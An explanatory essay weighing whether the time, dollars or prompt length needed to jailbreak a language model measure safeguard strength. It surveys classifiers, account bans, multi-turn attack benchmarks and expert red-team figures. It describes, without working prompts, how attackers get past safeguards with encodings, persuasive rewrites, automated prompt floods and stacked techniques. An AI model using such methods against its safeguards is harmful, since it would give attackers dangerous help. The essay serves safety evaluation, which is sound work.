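# Does a Costlier Jailbreak Mean a Safer AI Model?

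## What is a jailbreak, and what makes one costly?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can explain chemistry, biology and computer security to anyone who asks. Most people who ask have ordinary reasons, but some don't, so developers add safeguards, meaning anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give that help anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an attack through the user's own prompt "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

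Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. If every model will eventually be jailbroken, asking whether anyone can do it is not very informative, so developers and testers now ask how much work a jailbreak takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, describes a rise from minutes of an expert's time to hours. Whether such a rise is good evidence of safety depends on what the work consists of, who has to do it, and how often.

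### How developers protect a deployed model

In a harmless, made-up example, a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never reveal how a novel ends. The shop can put a safeguard in roughly three places.

Developers can build a safeguard into the model itself by training it on examples until it declines certain requests. This trained refusal is the oldest and most common safeguard. For example, when a customer asks who the murderer in a novel is, a chatbot trained this way says that it would rather not spoil the book.

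A developer can also surround the model with classifiers, separate programs that score text for how likely it is to be harmful and block it above some threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two. An input classifier examines the user's message, and an output classifier scores the reply as the model writes each word fragment and can cut it off partway through. Neither has to be perfect. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because what gets through one is usually stopped by another. However, a reply can look harmless until someone reads it next to the question, and Anthropic has since moved to a classifier that scores the two together. Because running this classifier on every conversation would take a lot of computing power, a less demanding check on the model's internal activity screens them all first and passes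 on only the suspicious ones.

Finally, the developer can act against the user. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI developer that suspends, then warns, then bans a user who keeps making suspicious requests. Identity checks make it hard to come back under another name, and in serious enough cases a staff member reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays a bounty for jailbreaks that outsiders report, and every 24 hours it retrains its model and classifiers on the jailbreaks it has learned about.

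Account enforcement affects the cost of a jailbreak differently from refusal training and classifiers. An attacker who gets past those two in a conversation has beaten them for that conversation, but still risks a ban with every attempt.

### Universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so whoever has it can keep reusing it. For the bookshop's chatbot, it would be wording that gets the ending of nearly any novel on the shelves, whereas a trick that gets a single ending is only a nuisance. The FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information, as opposed to a model saying something toxic once.

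Safety researchers care about universal jailbreaks because of uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. Sharma and colleagues consider a non-expert trying to carry out a long scientific process. This person can't check the model's answers, so they need a jailbreak that works reliably. It also has to work on most of the questions that come up, because the process has many steps, and it has to produce specific answers, because general knowledge is already in textbooks. A universal jailbreak meets all three needs, in effect turning the guarded model into an unguarded one.

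Testers differ on how many requests count as "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on at least 75% of the test requests in a domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers had to find one strategy for eight target questions, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Clymer and colleagues are stricter still, requiring the jailbreak to work automatically, or nearly so, on any question and to produce the same response as unrestricted access would. Stricter definitions generally take more work to meet, so hours or dollars from tests with different definitions are not directly comparable, even when both tests report "the cost of a universal jailbreak".

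### The vocabulary of testing

Red-teaming means making authorised attempts to break a system to test it. For example, the bookshop pays ten people to try to make its chatbot reveal endings and to tell the shop how they did it.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack obtains the blocked help. Someone who asks about twenty novels and gets fifteen endings has a rate of 75%. The two shares can differ, so it matters which one a tester means. If the same person asks about each novel ten times and gets each ending once, the rate is 100% by request and 10% by attempt.

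A static attack stays the same whatever the target does, as when a customer pastes one message unchanged into the chatbots of five bookshops. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack for the particular defence it faces, as when the customer reads each refusal and rewrites the message accordingly. Timm and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they use the word "dynamic" and require a repeated search against the live target. Sending follow-up messages written beforehand doesn't make an attack dynamic, and neither does using an AI model to rewrite the prompt if that model never sees how the target responded. NIST defines "adaptive" slightly differently, by the attacker's knowledge of the defences. In practice the two criteria go together, since attackers mostly learn about a defence by watching it respond.

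An attacker with black-box access sees only the system's responses, not its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or internal scores. The bookshop's customers have black-box access, because they can type and read but can't open the files on the shop's server. The paying customers of most AI companies have the same kind of access. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download, run and alter their weights.

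### Six meanings of "harder"

When people call one jailbreak harder than another, they may mean that:

- the prompt is longer;
- it combines more techniques;
- an expert needed more hours to find it;
- the search took more queries to the model;
- it cost more dollars;
- it called for a rarer skill.

The complexity of a jailbreak prompt often doesn't reflect the labour that went into it. A program can write a prompt of many thousands of words in a second, with almost no human labour, while an expert can spend a week arriving at one short sentence. Combining techniques also takes little labour. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, which allow more than a hundred million valid combinations, and for one part of their test they had software draw a thousand of these at random. The resulting prompts may look like the work of an ingenious person even though no person composed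 them.

Hours, queries and dollars also don't necessarily rise together. An automated search can send a hundred thousand queries overnight and take almost no human time. The dollar cost of those queries depends on the developer's price list, which has nothing to do with how good the safeguard is. Hours are also hard to compare, because an hour's work differs from person to person.

In a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, Anthropic separates two kinds of skill: expertise in the harmful field and expertise in handling language models. Someone who is good at network intrusion may be bad at jailbreaking, and vice versa. A safeguard that takes jailbreaking skill to bypass therefore hinders an intruder who lacks that skill only if the intruder can't borrow, buy or copy a jailbreak that someone else found.

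### Paying once and paying every time

All of these are ways of measuring attack cost, meaning what an attacker spends to succeed, in time, skill, queries or money. It has two parts. The development cost, *F*, is what it takes to find a working jailbreak, and the attacker pays it once. The cost per use, *c*, comes up each time the attacker uses the jailbreak, and it includes the risk of being caught. For *N* uses,

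total cost = *F* + *N* · *c*

and the average cost of a use is *F*/*N* + *c*. As *N* grows, the development cost shrinks towards nothing in the average, and *c* is what remains.

Which model is more expensive to attack can depend on how many harmful answers the attacker wants. In an invented example, a jailbreak for model A costs $10,000 to find and $1 to use, and one for model B costs $100 to find and $50 to use. The first harmful answer costs $10,001 on A and $150 on B, so anyone who measures only that will conclude that A is almost 67 times as hard to attack. But B becomes the more expensive model to attack after about 200 uses, and a thousand answers cost $11,000 on A and $50,100 on B.

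If one attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so *c* includes *a*/*p* in fees and effort for each answer. It also includes the chance of losing the account multiplied by the cost of replacing it, or by a much larger cost if the police get involved. Account enforcement has most of its effect through this second term, although bans can also slow the search for a jailbreak.

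An attacker may also have to incur *F* more than once. If the developer notices the jailbreak and patches it after *m* uses, the attacker has to find another, and the average cost per use can't fall below *F*/*m* + *c*. Fast patching therefore makes development cost more like a running cost. Sharing can lower an attacker's cost, because a person who gets a working jailbreak from somebody else may not incur *F* at all.

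This split resembles one in Anthropic's draft scale, though it is not standard terminology in the field. The scale's "discoverability" axis grades how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and its "ease of weaponization" axis grades the effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

A graph proposed by Clymer and colleagues also shows this split. It plots the number of harmful requests a tester has fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. A universal jailbreak that was hard to find but is easy to use would produce a long flat stretch of length *F*, followed by a steep climb. If every request needed its own new trick, the line would rise slowly and steadily from the start. Both testers might fulfill the last request after the same amount of time, but the universal jailbreak would help the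 next attacker much more.

The common measures map onto the formula as follows.

| Measure | Part of the cost it captures |
|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | Neither, reliably; adds a little to *c* where the developer charges by length |
| Number of techniques combined | Neither, reliably; adds to *F* if a person must work out the combination |
| Expert hours to a first universal jailbreak | *F*, in the labour of one kind of person |
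| Queries to a first success | *F* if the result is reusable; *c* if each request needs a new search |
| Dollars to find a universal jailbreak | *F*, and sometimes only the part that goes on model fees |
| Rarity of the skill | *F* if only the finder needs the skill; *c* if every user does |
| Attack success rate of a finished jailbreak | *c*, through the number of retries |
| Bans and identity checks | Mostly *c* |

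The measures that get the most attention are in the *F* rows. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses testers' self-reported development time, which is a measure of development cost. Timm and colleagues estimate how many dollars a hypothetical attacker should expect to spend to find one reusable jailbreak. They assume that the attacker already owns their toolkit and stops after finding one.

Another measure divides the average budget spent on each harmful request by the attack success rate. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that run over several turns of conversation, calls the result the expected cost per successful jailbreak. The number of requests tested cancels out, which makes it easier to compare tests of different sizes. It also means the formula has no separate term for a one-time cost that the attacker spreads over many requests.

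Current evaluations leave much of *c* unmeasured. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, they concentrate on model-level safeguards and don't cover everything around the model, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure some of what is missing. In their proposal, testers keep their accounts, but whenever they would have lost one, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks.

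### Two readings of a rising cost

Suppose a developer announces that the cost of jailbreaking its newest model has risen tenfold. We could interpret this in two ways.

On the deterrence reading, a higher cost means fewer harms. Clymer and colleagues state this idea most explicitly. They consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, each willing to spend a limited time attempting large-scale harm. Safeguards make an attempt take longer, even if they can be broken. The longer it takes, the more of these people run out of patience or money before they succeed. If evading the safeguards takes more time than the model's help would save, the model is no use to them.

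On the entry-fee reading, a higher cost affects only the first attacker. Once somebody has spent the extra hours or dollars to find a universal jailbreak, each use takes no more time or money than it did with the old model, for the finder and for anyone the finder tells. The tenfold rise is in *F*, a cost that most of the people who might do harm never bear.

The deterrence reading holds only if attackers can neither afford *F* nor avoid it, or if *c* rises too. For the entry-fee reading to hold, *c* must stay low and the jailbreak must keep working long enough for its finder to use it many times or pass it on.

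## Does a longer or more elaborate prompt show a stronger safeguard?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) found little sign in logs of real conversations that jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary messages, or that they became more complex as chatbots improved. We would expect both patterns if stronger safeguards forced attackers to write more elaborate prompts.

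### Jailbreaks in real conversations

Creo and colleagues pooled 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Some record the general public using chatbots, and others come from places where people try to make chatbots misbehave, such as red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON. Software scored each side of a conversation for toxicity from 0 to 1. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's text and the chatbot's scored above 0.5, as a failed jailbreak if only the user's did, and as normal otherwise. This produced about 36,000 successful jailbreaks, 74,000 failed ones and 2.1 million normal conversations, from which they drew a more balanced sample of 103,981 to analyse.

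They measured the complexity of what users wrote in twelve ways. The simplest is length. Another is variety of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A third is compressibility, how far a standard program can shrink a text by storing a repeated phrase once and pointing back to it.

Suppose one customer of the bookshop's chatbot writes "tell me the ending, tell me the ending, please tell me the ending", and another writes "which character turns out to be the murderer?" The first message has 13 words but only 5 different ones, so its vocabulary score is 0.38, and it compresses well because it mostly repeats one phrase. The second has 8 words, all different, so it scores 1 and hardly compresses. The second message is more complex on both measures, even though it is shorter. Creo and colleagues also measured predictability, using a small language model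 to estimate how likely each word was given the words before it.

They compared each pair of groups using Cliff's delta. If you pick one message at random from each group, delta is the probability that the first scores higher minus the probability that the second does. It runs from −1 to 1, and they treated anything within 0.15 of zero as negligible. They made 36 comparisons, across twelve measures and three pairs of groups. The mean delta was 0.016, and only three comparisons showed even a small effect, all of them between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The jailbreaks were somewhat longer in words (0.20), less varied in vocabulary (−0.18) and more compressible (−0.16). A delta of 0.20 means that the jailbreak is longer about 60% of the time.

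The mean of 0.016 makes the groups look more alike than they are, because positive and negative effects cancel out. The standard deviation of 0.085 is a better guide, though it is still small. The three effects may be a single effect, since longer texts repeat more words, and length correlated negatively with both of the other measures. Messages from two successive DEF CON events differed in length by 0.45, more than twice the gap between jailbreaks and normal conversations. How much people write may depend more on the task they were given at an event than on whether they are jailbreaking.

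Only one of the collections, a log of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covered a long enough period to show a trend. The complexity of users' messages hardly changed from month to month (mean delta −0.025). The chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 (−0.217) and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates to the models. If toxicity is any guide, the safeguards improved, but the complexity of the prompts did not reflect it.

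### Have attackers hit a ceiling?

Creo and colleagues argue that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, perhaps because of the limits of human language and thought, so developers can catch up with attackers instead of facing an endless arms race. Their data don't seem to support such a strong conclusion.

One reason is that toxicity is a poor measure of whether a jailbreak succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can be neutral in tone. A user who swears at a chatbot and has the swearing quoted back could therefore count as a successful jailbreaker. Politely obtaining instructions for making a nerve agent could count as a normal conversation. The jailbreaks that matter most for catastrophic misuse may thus be in the comparison group, where they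 would hide any difference between the groups.

People also tend to stop once something works. If a simple trick was enough in 2023, few users had reason to write a cleverer one, and any "ceiling" in the logs would be unrelated to human ability. The trend data predate the systems that would test this. Timm and colleagues date the deployment of Anthropic's classifiers to May 2025 and of OpenAI's multilayered defences to July 2025. Researchers could now repeat the analysis on newer logs, such as *sharetrawl*, a collection of publicly shared chats that includes more than 100,000 conversations from 2026.

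Creo and colleagues also tested whether complexity follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but still turn up fairly regularly. It didn't, and they take this as a sign that complexity is bounded. But the alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no maximum either and only make very complex prompts rarer than a power law would. Creo and colleagues accept that researchers might develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that laypeople then copy. This is a large exception, because only one person has to find a universal jailbreak for others to use it.

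In an earlier paper with an author in common, *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) analysed about 40,000 conversations in which red-teamers tried to provoke harmful output from Anthropic's early models. The most harmful fifth tended to be longer and less predictable than the most harmless fifth. This conflicts with Creo and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. Burden and colleagues compared successful attempts with failed ones, whereas the difference Creo and colleagues found was between jailbreaks and everyday chat, and both papers found the harmful group to be longer. Burden and colleagues' harmful and harmless groups also overlapped a lot. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation with a model that had no safety training, a predictor using only length and complexity would pick out the harmful one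 about 82% of the time. For a model trained on human feedback, this fell to 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Why a known attack gives only an upper bound

All these studies measure the attacks that people happened to write. A safeguard's strength depends on the simplest attack that would work, whether or not anyone has found it. Burden and colleagues define this formally. If ℓ(*C*) is the length of everything the user writes in conversation *C*, then the minimum conversational length for a harmful output *o* is

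MCL(*o*) = min { ℓ(*C*) : *C* gets the model to produce *o* }

They define a minimum complexity in the same way, using the amount of information in the user's words. The shortest conversation may not contain the least information. In an invented example, three conversations lead to the same harmful answer. One is long, one is short and cryptic, and one is fairly short and plain. The cryptic one is about a seventeenth as long as the longest, but they estimate that the plain one contains the least information.

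Any successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than that attack's length. Proving that its length is the minimum would mean ruling out every shorter prompt. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible 20-word sequences, which is too many to check. Burden and colleagues argue that the minimum can't be computed even in principle. This problem comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text, which no algorithm can calculate in general.

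The length of the shortest known jailbreak can mislead, because a much shorter one may also work. Suppose that in January a red-teamer gets past a model's safeguards with a 2,000-word prompt, the shortest anyone knows of. In March a colleague deletes one passage after another and finds that 20 of the words work just as well alone. If the developer changed nothing in between, the 20-word prompt would have worked in January too. The true minimum was therefore at most 20 words, and the January figure was at least a hundred times too high.

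If a second model's shortest known attack is 300 words, the first model looks almost seven times as hard to attack in January, when its shortest known attack is 2,000 words. In March, when the first model's shortest known attack is 20 words, the second looks fifteen times as hard to attack, though neither model has changed. If the first model's developer then blocks only the 20-word prompt, the shortest known attack is 2,000 words again, and the model's safeguard looks a hundred times stronger when judged by length.

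A short jailbreak is therefore much better evidence of a weak safeguard than a long jailbreak is of a strong one. A 20-word jailbreak shows that 20 words are enough, which is worrying if an ordinary person might think of them. When a 2,000-word jailbreak works, a 20-word one might have worked too.

Researchers have shortened real attacks without making them much less effective. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes an attack on a small open-weight model that kept a 100% success rate, as scored by one of two automated judges, when the prompt was cut from 9,569 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to 4,233. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed successful multi-turn jailbreaks by human red-teamers into single messages with less than half the tokens on average, and the short versions succeeded up to 17.5 percentage points more often. Part of that gain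 may come from extra chances, because the researchers scored each conversation by the best of three condensed versions. The short versions also relied on conversations that people had already put a lot of work into finding.

There is less to cut from an attack that a program has optimised. In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) studied strings that software builds token by token. They could remove a minority of the tokens without reducing the success rate, but most of the tokens contributed to it. This doesn't show that the strings are close to the minimum length, since a completely different, shorter string might also work.

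The same problem affects comparisons between safety techniques. Burden and colleagues compared the simplest harmful conversation for each of four types of model, and interpreted the results as an improvement over the model without safety training. But they had 1,401 clearly harmful conversations for that model and only 22 for the one with the strongest filtering. The simplest of 22 conversations will usually be more complex than the simplest of 1,401, even if the two models are equally easy to attack. They acknowledge that the small sample may have affected the figures.

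### Longer prompts and more turns

A more direct test is to keep the harmful request fixed and vary the length of the attack. *LatentBreak* (2025) gave an automated search a fixed number of steps to find text to put before a harmful request. The search succeeded more often as the allowed length of the text increased. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) examined prompts containing many examples and found that total length mattered more than the number of examples, with success rising sharply near 131,000 tokens.

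In both cases length helps the attacker, and adding it takes almost no effort. So a very long jailbreak may be a sign that the model's safeguards are weak against long inputs.

Attacks also seem to succeed more often when the conversation has more turns, but extra attempts may explain some or all of the increase. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for attacks with five turns, against 35% for a single message. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that if a tester counts success at any turn, each turn gives the attacker another chance. Five independent messages with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 0.88). Real retries aren't independent, because a request that fails once is more likely to fail again. Conversation may therefore still have helped, but the two percentages alone can't show that it did.

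Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, separated these effects. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they limited every attack to 10 exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different automated judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

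| Attack | Original settings | Limited exchanges | Limited exchanges, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack falls from first place to third, and Crescendo rises from last to second. Crescendo follows one fixed strategy, while X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan new ones. The extra planning helped against GPT-5, but Crescendo did best on the other three models under the strict conditions. Much of the apparent power of elaborate attacks came from more attempts or a lenient judge.

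Averages over many kinds of attack can also mislead. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could talk an AI agent into making payments it shouldn't. When attackers could use several turns, successes for one kind of attack rose from 1 in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183. Another kind rose from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666, and the rest barely changed. Nearly all of the effect came from one technique, so a reader who saw only the overall rate could wrongly conclude that longer conversations weaken the model in general.

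### Which combinations of techniques help

An attack can also be elaborate because it stacks many techniques. Timm and colleagues tested the thousand random combinations alongside 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together by hand from the same building blocks. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 385 of the expert's (77%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (about 2%) and 231 (about 46%).

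The expert did this mostly by being selective. Timm and colleagues estimated what each technique adds by subtracting the success rate of random combinations without it from the rate of those with it. The five techniques the expert favoured most, relative to the random set, all raised the success rate. The researchers also singled out five techniques from the random set that the expert had left out, and these made almost no difference or lowered the rate. Counting a prompt's techniques would give the useless ones the same weight as the effective ones.

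The expert seems to have exploited the same kinds of weakness as the random combinations. Both did best on the same models and domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that the expert's advantage came from knowing what to leave out, and that a less skilled attacker could find the same weaknesses with more tries.

Combining techniques often helps, as Timm and colleagues say. Zhang and colleagues combined the best parts of two attacks into one that beat both on 19 of 21 models. But Timm and colleagues allowed only one text transformation per prompt, such as an encoding, because chains of them tend to produce prompts that the model can't read. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) suggests a "sweet spot" where a prompt is complex enough to get past the safeguards and still clear enough for the model to give a harmful answer.

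Heavily disguised prompts rarely work on recent models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Claude models using the same 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, including encodings and standard templates, worked in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5. Rewriting each request once as a persuasive appeal, in ordinary language and with no feedback from the target, worked on 3.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.4% for Fable 5. On the newer Fable 5.1 it worked on 7.6%, close to the 8.8% for a branching search that responded to the model's refusals. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the comparison between versions is rough. Encoded text would score as highly complex on a measure like predictability, but it was in the least successful group of attacks in the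 study.

More capable models can also read more elaborate disguises, so more elaborate prompts become usable as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that complex ciphers made the answers of weaker Claude models much worse, while stronger models could decode the ciphers and lost much less. If next year's working jailbreaks are more intricate than this year's, one possible reason is that models have become better at reading them.

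In the tests by Timm and colleagues, none of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best. Neither model therefore has a universal jailbreak prompt whose length or elaborateness can be measured. The evidence that they are harder to attack comes from how many attempts failed.

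## What do the hours that experts need show?

The time someone needs to find a jailbreak may be a better guide to a safeguard's strength than the jailbreak's wording. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose red team has tested most of the big developers' models, published the main figure of this kind in December 2025. Its testers attacked the biological-misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and over 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

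### What the 40-fold comparison measures

The newer system's safeguards delayed the expert, but once the expert had jailbroken both systems, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. Here "worked" means that the system complied with the requests, which doesn't guarantee that its answers were accurate or that a novice could have followed them.

The two times also measure different things. The newer system required a new attack, so the 7 hours are a development cost in the cost formula. The 10 minutes cover only finding and reusing a public attack that somebody else had discovered, and nobody knows how long that person took.

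If the unknown person spent three hours finding the older system's jailbreak, then finding one from scratch took a little over twice as long on the newer system, at 7 hours. If they spent 20 minutes, it took about 21 times as long. If somebody posts the newer system's jailbreak online, the next expert may need only 10 minutes there too, and the increase would disappear without any change to either system.

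The comparison still shows some progress. Real attackers can read the internet, so a system that a public attack can break is less secure than one that it can't. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take seven hours. In the same talk he called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

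The number 40 is only a rough measure for other reasons too. The institute did not name the two systems. If they come from different companies, part of the gap may reflect which company is more careful, not what changed in six months. But the testers also had six more months of practice when they attacked the newer system, and Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. With their old skills, the testers might have needed much longer than 7 hours, in which case the ratio understates the improvement.

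Luck also affects these times, because each comes from a single test. If new jailbreaks turned up at random at a steady rate, one success after 7 hours would be consistent with a true average from about 2 hours to about 280. Experts learn as they go, so their searches are less random and the real range is probably narrower. But we can't tell from one search whether the newer system typically takes 4 hours or 20.

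### Differences between companies and kinds of request

Davies gave an example of a model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This 30-fold difference within one model is not much smaller than the 40-fold difference between the institute's two systems. He also said that, across companies, some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours.

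A company can therefore truthfully announce that its model withstands expert attacks for hours on the same day that somebody posts a screenshot of the model's vile output. Davies thinks this is one reason outsiders find the state of jailbreaking so hard to follow.

The UK AI Security Institute attributes the unevenness mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences and where that work goes. Some safeguards, such as an extra monitoring model, may cover only one category of request. Biology may also be easier to protect than other fields, because a developer can block requests more freely when few people have an innocent reason to make them. Even within a covered category, the institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. An attacker who needs only those answers needs to spend no time on a jailbreak, however many hours a universal one takes.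 The safeguards on open-weight models, whose refusal training anyone can cheaply remove, also failed very quickly.

The claim that a model takes five hours to jailbreak is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of request. An average over all kinds would hardly help, since the strength of the model's biology safeguards is irrelevant to an attacker who wants help with a cyberattack.

### Do smarter models resist better?

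Some researchers once expected models to become hard to jailbreak simply by becoming smart enough to recognize the user's intent. If they were right, the rise in the hours experts need would be a by-product of general progress, and we could expect it to continue.

The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. More capable models resisted slightly better, but the relationship was weak. In a straight-line fit, GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

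Capability may still have an effect. Companies differ so much in how hard they work on safeguards that those differences could hide it. The data are also success rates from a competition, so they don't measure how many more hours experts need to jailbreak a smarter model. But they do fit Davies's view that the 40-fold rise came from targeted work by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training.

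Greater capability can even help the attacker, because a user and a model may be able to communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. A developer who upgrades the model but not the monitor may therefore make the system quicker to jailbreak.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published much larger numbers of hours, but of a different kind. To test an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack it for two months. The 183 participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, this early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

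That drawback matters for any measure of the effort an attack takes, because a chatbot that refuses everything would be impossible to jailbreak. More hours indicate a better safeguard only if ordinary users can still get their questions answered.

Anthropic later reported that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. One participant in the company's bounty programme still found a universal jailbreak. The UK institute has since beaten Constitutional Classifiers with an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

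The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, is less of a burden on everyone but attackers. It adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, made 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. As of Anthropic's 2026 report, none had found a universal jailbreak for the eight target questions.

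The institute's 7 hours are how long an expert took to succeed, while these 1,700 hours are the combined time of many sessions in which nobody did. Their ratio therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's system is over 200 times as hard to break. If a hundred people worked for 17 hours each, they would also total 1,700 hours, but none of them would have found a jailbreak that takes one person 40 hours of building on their own earlier results.

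If we ignore this problem and assume that jailbreaks turn up at random at a steady rate, an average wait of less than about 570 hours would give under a 5% chance of going 1,700 hours without one. An average wait of 570 hours would still be impressive, but the estimate applies only to people like these red-teamers, using the methods they used. They also averaged about 116 attempts an hour, or one every half-minute, so most attempts can't have been carefully composed from scratch.

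Anthropic's tests also show why the quality of a jailbroken model's answers should be measured alongside the hours needed to break it. Two families of attack still worked against the first-generation classifiers, but they made the model less capable. Under some of these attacks, its score on the hardest part of GPQA fell from 74% to as low as 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four options. An attacker who gets a model this weakened after ten hours has gained much less than one who gets the model at full strength in the same time. Anthropic found that the loss varied a lot between attacks, and it worries that attackers will find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

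### OpenAI's models in 2026

For each major model, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a system card that describes the company's safety tests and their results. Its 2026 cards add to the record of expert attacks, mostly in cybersecurity.

OpenAI reported that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got harmful answers to every malicious cybersecurity query that OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked through a task over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration mistake in the version it sent back prevented the institute from checking whether the final set-up worked. The six hours therefore apply to a slightly different system from the one customers got, and nobody outside OpenAI measured how long the final system would take to jailbreak.

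The six hours were for cybersecurity and the seven hours in 2025 were for biology, so the shorter time doesn't show that protection got weaker. In Davies's earlier example, jailbreaks for other kinds of harm took 10 minutes, so six hours for cybersecurity may be a sign that OpenAI has extended serious protection to a second field. It is hard to be sure, because the model and the requests were different.

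A New York Times report from May 2026, which ran in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), also says it took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. When another chatbot, which the newspaper agreed not to name, refused to help with anthrax, four experts at the institute used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. An "expert hour" for a team like this can therefore include a lot of work by software. If the team built that software for earlier tests, the hours for the latest model don't include the time spent building it. A newcomer with the same knowledge but no such tools would need longer.

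The institute had more success with GPT-5.6, which followed in July. OpenAI reported several rounds of testing, with repairs to the safeguards between rounds. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. They appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact on public tests, and some worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI most wanted to stop jailbreaks that work for long tasks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

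A real attacker would probably have needed more time. OpenAI let the institute read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and showed it in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. Ordinary customers see none of this. Such access makes sense for finding and fixing as many weaknesses as possible, but it makes "within hours" a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

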